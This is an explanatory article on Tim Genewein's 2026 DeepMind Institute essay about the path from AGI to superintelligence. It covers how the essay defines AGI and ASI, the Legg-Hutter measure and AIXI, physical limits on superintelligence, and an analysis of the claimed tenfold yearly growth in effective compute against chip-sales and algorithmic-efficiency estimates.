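# Tim Genewein's essay "What comes after AGI?" and its account of the path from AGI to superintelligence

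## The essay, its author and where it came from

*What comes after AGI?* (2026) is an essay by Tim Genewein, a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, about how artificial intelligence might develop after it reaches human level. It appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind had started two months earlier. The page is dated 19 November 2026, though some accounts give the 20th. The essay grew out of *From AGI to ASI*, a long report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), fourteen authors in all, posted in June.

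Genewein writes about the period between AGI and ASI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks people care about. Genewein argues that effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) grows at least tenfold a year, and that the cost of AI work will collapse. He expects cognitive work to then become a cheap, standardized commodity, which he calls cognitive industrialization. He sees four paths onward from AGI: larger models and more data, new kinds of AI system, many agents working together, and AI that improves AI. The paths can run at the same time and compound. In his view, the period after AGI is shifting from a subject for philosophical speculation to one for empirical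 research and governance. The institute's founders ask for interdisciplinary thinking about AGI, so the intended readers presumably include economists and policymakers as well as engineers.

### Some basic terms

In this literature, a *model* is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. It processes text in *tokens*, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word, and writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting the next.

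*Training* sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of human-made data and adjust the parameters slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Then they tune the model to follow instructions and, through reinforcement learning, to succeed at tasks where good results can be rewarded. Genewein and his co-authors report that over the past year these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. After training, the parameters are frozen, so the model does not keep learning from its work, though researchers are trying to change that. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers.

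An *agent* is a model that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Software gives the model a task and some tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment. The model writes out an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds, and each one requires more inference.

*Compute* means the amount of calculation, counted in elementary arithmetic operations, and loosely also the chips that perform it. By a rule of thumb from Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work on scaling laws, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference about two. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations, while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. The training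 run therefore takes as much calculation as 30 billion answers. This difference matters for much of Genewein's argument, because an organization with enough chips to train a model can also run a great many copies of it.

### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute opened in September 2026. In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) reported on 16 September that it has three directors. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, is also the institute's managing editor. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, is now the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. In their launch essay, the directors wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but that the directors expect these gaps to close soon. They named cybersecurity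 and biological risks as present concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one.

Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive six weeks earlier. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. 9to5Google (2026) quoted the announcement that Hassabis would keep working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". The institute fits that role, and Kavukcuoglu is not among its directors.

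The DeepMind Institute describes its essays as conversation starters that carry their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". Its directors expect contributors to come from Google, Google DeepMind and the wider research community, and expect them to disagree. In early essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made a case for keeping AI reasoning readable to humans, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven economic policies, and Stephen Cave wrote on utopianism. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, published on 24 September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) proposed that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. Genewein's third path is similar but concerns the step after AGI.

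The disclaimer has limits, though. Legg, a founder of the laboratory, edits the platform and co-wrote the report from which Genewein's essay derives. The essay is Genewein's own, but Legg has already endorsed its main argument.

Google DeepMind also has a stake in this forecast. It builds the systems whose growth Genewein projects, and Google pays for the computing power behind them. That spending is easier to justify to readers who believe that each year of it brings superintelligence closer. Constantin notes that in August 2026 a DeepMind executive tied AI spending to machines that improve themselves, which is Genewein's fourth path. But the company also has a reason to avoid such forecasts, since predicting systems more capable than whole organizations invites regulation. Legg has also expressed caution. He told the *Financial Times* in September that it was premature to declare AGI achieved,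 and that a call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, to slow the release of frontier models without pausing it was "worth considering".

That stake is a reason to check the numbers against outside estimates, but the figure for effective compute is hard to check. It depends partly on how fast algorithms improve, and the leading laboratories do not publish their algorithmic gains in full. Genewein and his co-authors concede that anyone working from public data can estimate these gains only indirectly.

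### The report of June 2026

The report's authors come from several fields. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. In 2007 he and Legg, who is also an author, proposed a general measure of intelligence based on performance across all computable tasks. The report uses this measure informally to place AGI and ASI on a scale. Other authors, such as Allan Dafoe and Iason Gabriel, work on the governance and ethics of AI.

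The report first characterizes ASI and its limits. It then surveys the theory of universal AI, which describes the upper end of the scale, followed by the four pathways and the obstacles that might slow progress along them. Genewein's essay covers the four pathways in the same order and gives each its own section. The essay opens with sections on the continuum of general intelligence and on cognitive industrialization, and it follows the pathways with a section on the many roads to ASI. It has no separate heading for the theory of universal AI or for the obstacles, so the report is the better place to look for objections to the argument.

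It is also a cautious document. Its authors say they cannot rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating, which is weaker than predicting that it will. If it does, they expect a series of transformative changes in society, rather than the single change many people imagine when AGI arrives. They say AI speeds up research, but research demands more and more effort as a field matures. The outcome depends on the difference between these two rates, which is hard to measure early on, so they recommend using several forecasting models and revising them often.

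Genewein and his co-authors submitted the report to the preprint server arXiv on 12 June 2026, five months before the essay appeared. In it they list seven bottlenecks:

- a shortage of good training data;
- demand for money, energy and materials that grows too fast;
- the possibility that large neural networks, the basis of today's models, are not sufficient for AGI;
- research that gets harder as a field matures;
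- an "abstraction barrier", meaning that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones;
- the difficulty of evaluating systems that surpass their evaluators;
- deliberate slowdown, whether after accidents, misuse or public backlash.

Two summaries of the report give a different number of constraints. Both ypyl (2026), in *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence*, and arxiviq, in a summary also titled *From AGI to ASI*, count six. ypyl, at least, does not follow the report's own grouping, listing the "embodied bottleneck", the slowness of experiments in the physical world, as a separate constraint, whereas Genewein and his co-authors discuss it under the abstraction barrier.

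### Earlier versions of the idea

The last of the four paths is the oldest, dating to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction on which AIXI rests, expressed the idea in equations in 1985. In his model, a fixed yearly budget buys artificial researchers, who make computers cheaper, so the same budget buys more researchers the next year. The rate of improvement therefore rises, and the equations predict infinite progress at a finite date, though Solomonoff expected physical limits to prevent this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered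 several routes, including brain emulation and better networks of minds. He made the speed of the transition depend on the effort applied to improving a system, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. The 2026 report's comparison of acceleration with rising difficulty is similar to that ratio. The report adds two decades of theory about ideal agents and measurements from real AI systems, which Good and Solomonoff did not have.

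### Reception

Press accounts of the essay appeared within days. In Greece, Koumpouras (2026) covered it on 20 November in *Google Deepmind*, under a headline saying that AI would soon pass a critical threshold. In Brazil, Fraga (2026) described the four paths on 23 November in *DeepMind aponta quatro caminhos para a chegada da superinteligência artificial*. Both headlines attribute the forecast to DeepMind despite the institute's disclaimer, although Koumpouras names Genewein as the researcher behind it. Koumpouras also describes the tenfold annual growth as growth in computing power. Genewein's figure is for effective compute, which includes better algorithms, and hardware alone grows more slowly.

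Readers had already interpreted the June report in conflicting ways. Its authors write that under recursive improvement, where AI speeds up the development of better AI, capabilities could explode, taper off fairly quickly, or do anything in between. They leave how much each bottleneck matters as an open research question. ypyl went further than the text does, taking it as an argument that bottlenecks will make the transition gradual, with no sudden intelligence explosion.

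The newsletter fasterplease raised the opposite suspicion in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. Its writer cited a passage where Genewein and his co-authors caution that ASI would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the energy of a star). The writer remarked that including such a list made it seem likelier that they do think ASI capable of these things, especially as Hassabis has spoken of comparable marvels. This guess about their private beliefs is hard to test, but the text lends it a little support. The limits they set out for ASI are very general, such as the speed of light, the energy cost of computation and the existence of problems that no program can solve. They acknowledge that such limits do not easily settle whether a given feat, such as curing ageing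 or simulating a full human brain, is possible.

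## How the essay defines AGI and superintelligence

In the report behind Genewein's essay, human-level AGI is one point on a continuous scale of intelligence. ASI lies well above it, and the scale ends at a mathematical ideal that no computer can reach. Genewein and colleagues argue that such a scale needs no precise boundary between AGI and ASI, as long as the two lie far apart. The report expands ASI as "artificial general superintelligence", a term the essay's standfirst also uses. The word "general" excludes systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

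### The two thresholds

The exact thresholds come from the report. The bar for AGI is the median human, but Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many cognitive tasks, because current models already are. In their view, these models still lack generality.

The bar for ASI is much higher. At a minimum, an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and culture available in 2010, and it needs less time than they do, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of expert work, and the ASI would have to do better within about a year. The report compares such a group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. It also idealizes the group by counting the best result that people recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether through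 one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size. The figures are illustrative, and the report's summary refers only to thousands of experts and to years.

The 2010 clause keeps the threshold for superintelligence from moving as better tools and education make people more capable. Without it, in the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task, so no system could ever count as superintelligent. The definition therefore limits the humans to 2010 technology, with which, in the essay's judgment, even a very large group could not build ASI within ten years.

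The clause does not entirely exclude AI from the human side. Starting from 2010 technology, researchers had built the language model GPT-3 and the second version of AlphaFold by the end of 2020, and a hypothetical group of tens of thousands could presumably make similar tools along the way. For AGI, the comparison is with "today's humans", without a fixed year. The definition also doesn't specify whether those humans may use an AI assistant, which matters more every year.

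The essay rejects another definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. This standard could be far harder to meet, since people might still improve an AI's results long after the AI alone had overtaken any group of people. The essay rejects it partly because it suggests that humans would be obsolete, whereas somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

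### The Legg-Hutter score

Behind these informal thresholds is Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It treats a task as an *environment*, which receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The score is the agent's expected reward, added up over every environment that a computer program could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

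Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The complexities below are invented, and real ones would be much larger.

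| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing one button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Win a small board game | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0156, or about 0.20. The generalist scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.0016, or about 0.33, out of a possible 0.39. Perfect play at the board game adds only 0.0156 to the specialist's total, so a system like AlphaGo would score low on this scale.

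The same weighting makes the score awkward as a practical measure. A single environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Environments of that kind are numerous enough to matter collectively, but the few that people care about, such as running a hospital, barely affect the score. According to the report, the score could be restricted to tasks of present or future human interest, but it would then lose many of its mathematical guarantees.

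Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to the idea of a scale of intelligence. He notes that the psychologist Edwin Boring, explaining the new intelligence tests in 1923, could define intelligence only as the capacity to do well in them. Legg and Hutter themselves collected about seventy expert definitions, no two of which fully agreed. Brock thinks nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it is, comes in amounts.

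The Legg-Hutter score does give an amount, but that amount depends on the choice of weights. The weights depend on each task's complexity, which in turn depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Suppose that in another language the board game takes 2 bits and pressing one button takes 6. The specialist's score then rises to 0.32, the generalist's drops to 0.14, and their order reverses. The choice of language also matters beyond small examples like this one. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can behave very badly with an unlucky choice of reference machine, and they concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is subjective.

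The ranking of the two toy agents depends on the weights because each agent beats the other in at least one environment. An agent that did better in all three environments would rank first under any positive weights. An ASI comes close to this, since by definition it outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task, so Brock's objection only slightly weakens the distinction between AGI and ASI. The objection is a bigger problem for claims about how intelligent an uneven system is, or how fast intelligence is growing. Genewein and colleagues accept part of it, noting that agents with similar scores can have very different strengths.

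### AIXI, the end of the scale

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones a higher initial probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation well become more probable. It then works out the expected reward of each possible action across all the remaining hypotheses, including the rewards of later actions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Without any special rule for exploration, it tries something new only when the information is likely to lead to more reward later.

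AIXI is optimal only on average across environments, weighted by its own initial probabilities, so another agent can beat it in a given environment, for example by being built for that environment. AIXI is also a method of learning, so it is fairer to compare it with a language model's design and training procedure than with a finished model, which has the advantage of all the text it has seen.

No computer can run AIXI. Its hypotheses include infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually stop. A computer therefore has no general way to check whether a program that has produced nothing so far will make a correct prediction, so it cannot calculate the exact probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for a similar reason, since a shorter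 program for the same environment might still be running.

Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each steady gain in intelligence. AIXI also cannot represent itself, because it reasons only about computable environments and an environment that contains AIXI is not computable. The original theory therefore does not cover an agent that is part of its world or meets another like itself. A 2025 extension cited in the report addresses both problems.

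A model that predicts enormous amounts of varied text has to find regularities in it, which can be seen as a crude version of AIXI's prediction step that is feasible to compute. Planning and tools would supply the rest. Genewein and colleagues think this similarity gives some reason to expect that current methods could achieve a great deal, though they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own for building an engine.

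### What digital minds gain from more compute

An AI system's complete description is a program and its data, and a brain has no equivalent that anyone can read out. The report's authors derive six advantages from this difference, all of which grow with computing power:

- Input and output: current language models can take in several books in seconds.
- Processing speed: more compute can make a chain of reasoning run faster, or run many chains side by side.
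- Memory: a system can memorize large parts of the internet and keep far more in working memory than a person can.
- Independence from hardware: the same system can move to a newer or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- Exact copying: a copy includes everything the original has learned, and operators can back it up, pause it and restart it.
- Shared experience: systems can store and replay one another's records, and identical copies can pool the adjustments that each makes to its parameters while learning.

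The last two have no human counterpart. Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first, whereas a second copy of a trained model needs only another set of chips. Many fast copies of an AGI might amount to a weak form of ASI. But sharing experience is less useful while models don't keep learning after training. The essay cautions that even where systems can learn from records, watching another agent act may not be enough to learn how to act.

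Biology has advantages too. Analog computation may use less energy, and digital systems have to convert between analog and digital signals to interact with the physical world. The report also cites an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people communicate slowly and can share very little of what they think, so they have to build rich internal models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data may never need to build them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of our abstractions anyway, though the report leaves open whether that is enough.

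### The limits on any superintelligence

Some limits come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to go halfway around the Earth's surface. An ordinary 3-gigahertz processor completes 200 million cycles in that time, so the parts of a worldwide system would run much of the time without current information from each other. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to a principle Rolf Landauer formulated in 1961. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space.

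Some work also depends on physical processes that take time. Researchers cannot yet simulate weather, living organisms or whole economies precisely enough to replace every experiment, and building things takes time and energy. The tenfold speed requirement in the definition of ASI therefore cannot hold for every task. For example, if a study has to follow patients for ten years, even a superintelligent system cannot complete the same study in one. It might find another way to answer the question, or the words "virtually all" might exempt such tasks.

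Ignorance sets further limits, because measurements have finite precision and a small error can ruin a long forecast. There are also mathematical limits, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's result about halting programs, which apply to any computer. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, identifies many that seem to need impractical amounts. Some of these limits are conjectures, though, and could turn out to be false. The revised report lists AI-produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain basic logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

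Even a proven limit often leaves a lot of room for strong performance. Perfect chess would require searching an impossibly large tree of moves, yet chess programs beat every human without searching anywhere near all of it. In practice, it matters how good an approximation can be and how many resources it needs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that for many problems, the only way to find out may be to build and run the approximation. Forecasts of what an ASI could do therefore have to rely mainly on experiment, as theory rules out little that people want it to do.

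### Current systems against the definitions

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra by declaring in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

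One of the results that the AGI Society examined depended heavily on the setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without any instructions in words. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The second score seems fairer for comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. If a *system* includes the software around the model, this score suggests that Astra had already mastered this kind of exploration. However, this is only one benchmark, and the report's definition covers most cognitive tasks.

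Mathematics is the most extreme example of AI's uneven ability. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and to separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory. A computer checked the Riemann proof. A 16-year-old high school student also produced new results by running AI software from her laptop. Yet the report, whose revised text already covers some of that autumn's mathematics, still identifies clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. Most employees can learn a new job over several months and remember it, but this is hard for a model whose parameters do not change.

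The Riemann proof can also serve as a rough test of the ASI threshold. Mathematicians had worked on the problem since 1859, including the ten years after 2010, without success. The comparison is loose because they were never a coordinated group of tens of thousands, but AI did contribute to a proof that the whole field had failed to find. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. A system can apparently come near the ASI threshold in one subject before it clearly passes the AGI threshold overall, and a single position on the scale would not show this.

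An older scheme from Google DeepMind handles unevenness better in some respects. In a 2023 paper on levels of AGI, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg and Dafoe, rated systems separately on performance and generality. The five performance levels are Emerging, Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th), Virtuoso (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). AlphaFold could therefore be rated Superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were rated general but only Emerging.

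The report equates its AGI with Competent AGI, but the two definitions don't match exactly. The 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that translates has to equal the median translator. A median taken over all humans would be far easier to reach, since most people cannot translate between any given pair of languages. The paper also counts the ability to learn new skills as part of generality, so current models' weakness in continual learning counts directly against them. The report's definition of ASI is stricter than the paper's because it requires a system to outperform large groups as well as every individual.

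These differences affect how one reads forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Patel appears to mean AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches experts but does not surpass them somewhere between AGI and ASI. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 even if ASI, as they define it, has not arrived by then.

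Bratton and colleagues suggest that AGI may emerge as a society of agents, which raises a different difficulty. Comparing such a society with one median person would be odd, and the number of agents counted could decide the result. The report's definition of ASI avoids this problem by letting a single ASI consist of millions of instances and using large groups of humans as the standard.

A direct test of whether a system had reached that bar would need tens of thousands of experts to work for a decade on many different problems without modern technology. The essay acknowledges that this is hopeless as a benchmark, and that nobody has a good substitute for measuring general ability above human level. Everyday requests would not reveal an ASI either, since a much weaker system can also answer them. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI can form new concepts by asking whether it could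 arrive at general relativity with only the information Einstein had. But today's internet contains the answer, so the experimenters would first have to train a system on nothing written after the early 1900s.

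## The claim that effective compute grows tenfold a year

The tenfold figure is the product of three growth rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5x a year, investment in AI hardware about 2.5x, and algorithmic efficiency about 3x. More money buys more chips, newer chips do more computation per dollar, and more efficient algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance. The rates therefore multiply to 11.25 (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. The essay uses the same three rates, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI成本或暴降百万倍！谷歌DeepMind预测：未来10年脑力劳动将迎来工业化* (2026).

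### The three growth rates

Effective compute would grow about 32 billion-fold in ten years at 11.25x a year, but only 10 billion-fold, less than a third as much, at the rounded rate of 10x. The shares in this table are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Share of growth | Period behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5x | 58-fold | 17% | Six decades |
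| Investment in hardware | 2.5x | 9,500-fold | 38% | The last decade |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 59,000-fold | 45% | Since 2012 |

Computing power per dollar has the longest record. It grows because the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and because of related improvements in manufacturing. Genewein and colleagues consider this rate perhaps the least uncertain of the three, but it contributes least.

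They cite no separate measurement for the 2.5x growth in investment. That rate gives 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, which is close to the roughly 4x annual growth in computation used in the largest training runs over the past decade. This is a loose check, because a developer can also enlarge its biggest run by training for longer or using a larger share of the available chips.

The evidence for algorithmic progress begins with image recognition. In 2012 the network AlexNet set a record on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and later networks have matched its accuracy with less and less computation. Genewein and colleagues say the computation required has fallen at about twice the rate of Moore's law, "that is 3x per year". But twice the rate of a process that compounds at 1.5x a year is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25x a year. In one of the two papers they cite here, Danny Hernandez and Tom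 Brown (2020) found that the requirement halved every 16 months, which is only 1.7x a year. Work on language models supports the 3x figure better. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pretraining computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8x a year.

### The projection for today's agents

According to 凤凰网, the essay projects that the effective number of AI agents at today's level could grow more than 1,000-fold by 2030 and more than a billion-fold within ten years, if the trends continue. Tenfold annual growth from November 2026 would produce a 1,000-fold increase by November 2029. Ten years at that rate would produce a 10 billion-fold increase. A billion-fold increase requires about 7.9x a year, so the ten-year projection leaves some margin for slower growth.

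Genewein and colleagues give reasons for allowing a margin. Developers might spend much of the new compute on research or on simulations that generate training data, and useful work might require larger models that need more compute to run. The projection also holds the agent's ability fixed, so a future agent that needs 100 times as much compute would take the place of 100 of today's agents.

In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Stewart (2026) gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. A billion times that would be about 240 million agents for every living person. People probably wouldn't want that many copies of a 2026 assistant, so most of the capacity would presumably go to better models or longer reasoning.

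### Chip sales since 2024

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, which are based on company accounts and other disclosures, can be used to check the two hardware factors together. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. This figure includes both higher spending and better chips, so it is comparable to the report's combined rate of 3.75x, not to its rate for investment alone, which is also 2.5x.

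If computing power per dollar still grew 1.5x a year, their result implies that spending on chips grew only about 1.7x a year. Alternatively, spending may have grown faster while high prices limited how much computing power each dollar bought.

Multiplying 2.5x by the report's 3x for algorithms gives 7.5x a year, or about 560 million-fold in ten years. That is roughly one eighteenth of the 10 billion-fold that tenfold annual growth would give, but growth at 7.5x would reach 10 billion-fold only about 17 months later. It would reach 1,000-fold in spring 2030 and a billion-fold in just over ten years and three months. The essay's figures for agents therefore roughly hold at the slower rate, but the tenfold claim holds only if algorithms improve faster than 3x a year.

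The measured growth rate also depends on the period chosen. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia's H100 chip was new. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total computing power of installed AI chips had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, a period that includes this surge. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, growth in installed computing power will approach that rate as newer chips make up more of the total.

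There is some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the latest quarter that the estimate covers. A single product can quickly change the growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

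The leading laboratories are also growing faster than the market. Anthropic's spending on computing has increased about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth at this pace could keep the largest training runs on their old trend for a while even if total chip sales grow more slowly. But laboratories cannot outgrow the market indefinitely, because doing so requires taking an ever larger share of it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, argues that the two companies are on course to control most usable computing power within a few years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total.

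### The capacity to run agents

Another Epoch AI estimate is much higher. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6x in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6x. Both figures count all the chips sold so far, but the first also accounts for how quickly chips can move data.

For each token a language model writes, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A hypothetical chip might read 8 terabytes a second and perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a model's 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, the chip can read them 80 times a second, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second. Each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the arithmetic units could handle 25,000 tokens a second and are idle more than 99% of the time when serving that one user.

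Serving many users together helps, because one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's earlier tokens, and this record is long for an agent hundreds of steps into a task. Large models also run across many chips, which have to exchange data constantly. A new generation of chips with faster memory and connections can therefore run many more agents, even if their arithmetic speed improves less.

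The 4.6x figure is therefore a better guide than 2.5x to the number of agents, but it covers only one year, and Li expects the pace to slow. Raw computing power is more relevant for training, which keeps the arithmetic units much busier.

Multiplying 4.6x by the 3x gain in algorithms would give almost 14x a year, well above the essay's 10x, but this could count some gains twice. The report's 3x for inference comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who took the fall in the price of running open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. If they used hardware prices per arithmetic operation, the 3x would still include gains from faster memory, counted as gains from algorithms.

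### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10²⁴. The new method is ten times as efficient, so a developer that uses 10²⁵ operations with it has an effective compute of 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, explains two ways to estimate such efficiency gains from released models.

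One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how quickly that minimum fell. There are often only a few suitable models, and this method has sometimes produced absurd rates such as 30,000x a year. The other method is to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on compute and time. This uses more of the data, but the results depend on the model's assumptions. In one such paper, the post's author assumed that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

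Including error bars, published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, though most of the central figures are several-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that nearly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they concern different things. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining compute requirements halve every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed that his own field's progress was about 4x a year, and Gundlach and colleagues used prices to derive a figure of 3x a year for the cost of running models.

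More recent estimates tend to be higher. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ho and colleagues that found about 6x a year for modern models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025, including improvements made after pretraining. This estimate comes from a line drawn through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

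The word "catch-up" limits what that result shows. A small model can learn from a larger model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and its training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Gains of this kind let followers reach an existing level with less compute, but the first developer to reach that level has no better model to copy. The 60x rate may describe how fast abilities spread after they first appear, and it would be risky to use it for how fast the leading models improve.

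The estimates could also be too high, because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work. But most of the older data leaves out post-training, where much recent progress has occurred. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month halving, covers only pretraining and describes the future rate as unclear.

The newsletter post's guess, taking all training into account, is about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2x and 50x. Multiplying the ends of that range by the 2.5x annual growth in chip sales gives effective compute growth of 5x and 125x a year. The report's choice of 3x is near the bottom of the 2x to 50x range, so "conservative" is fair for this factor. It is harder to defend for hardware, given the sales figures since 2024.

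### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, so that algorithms would improve 3x a year whatever happened to computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They started from an estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then took important innovations from those years out of small models and measured how much efficiency was lost.

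The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other papers, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold gain. The total for small models is therefore below 100-fold, or at most about 1.5x a year, compared with 2.5x a year for the full 22,000-fold gain.

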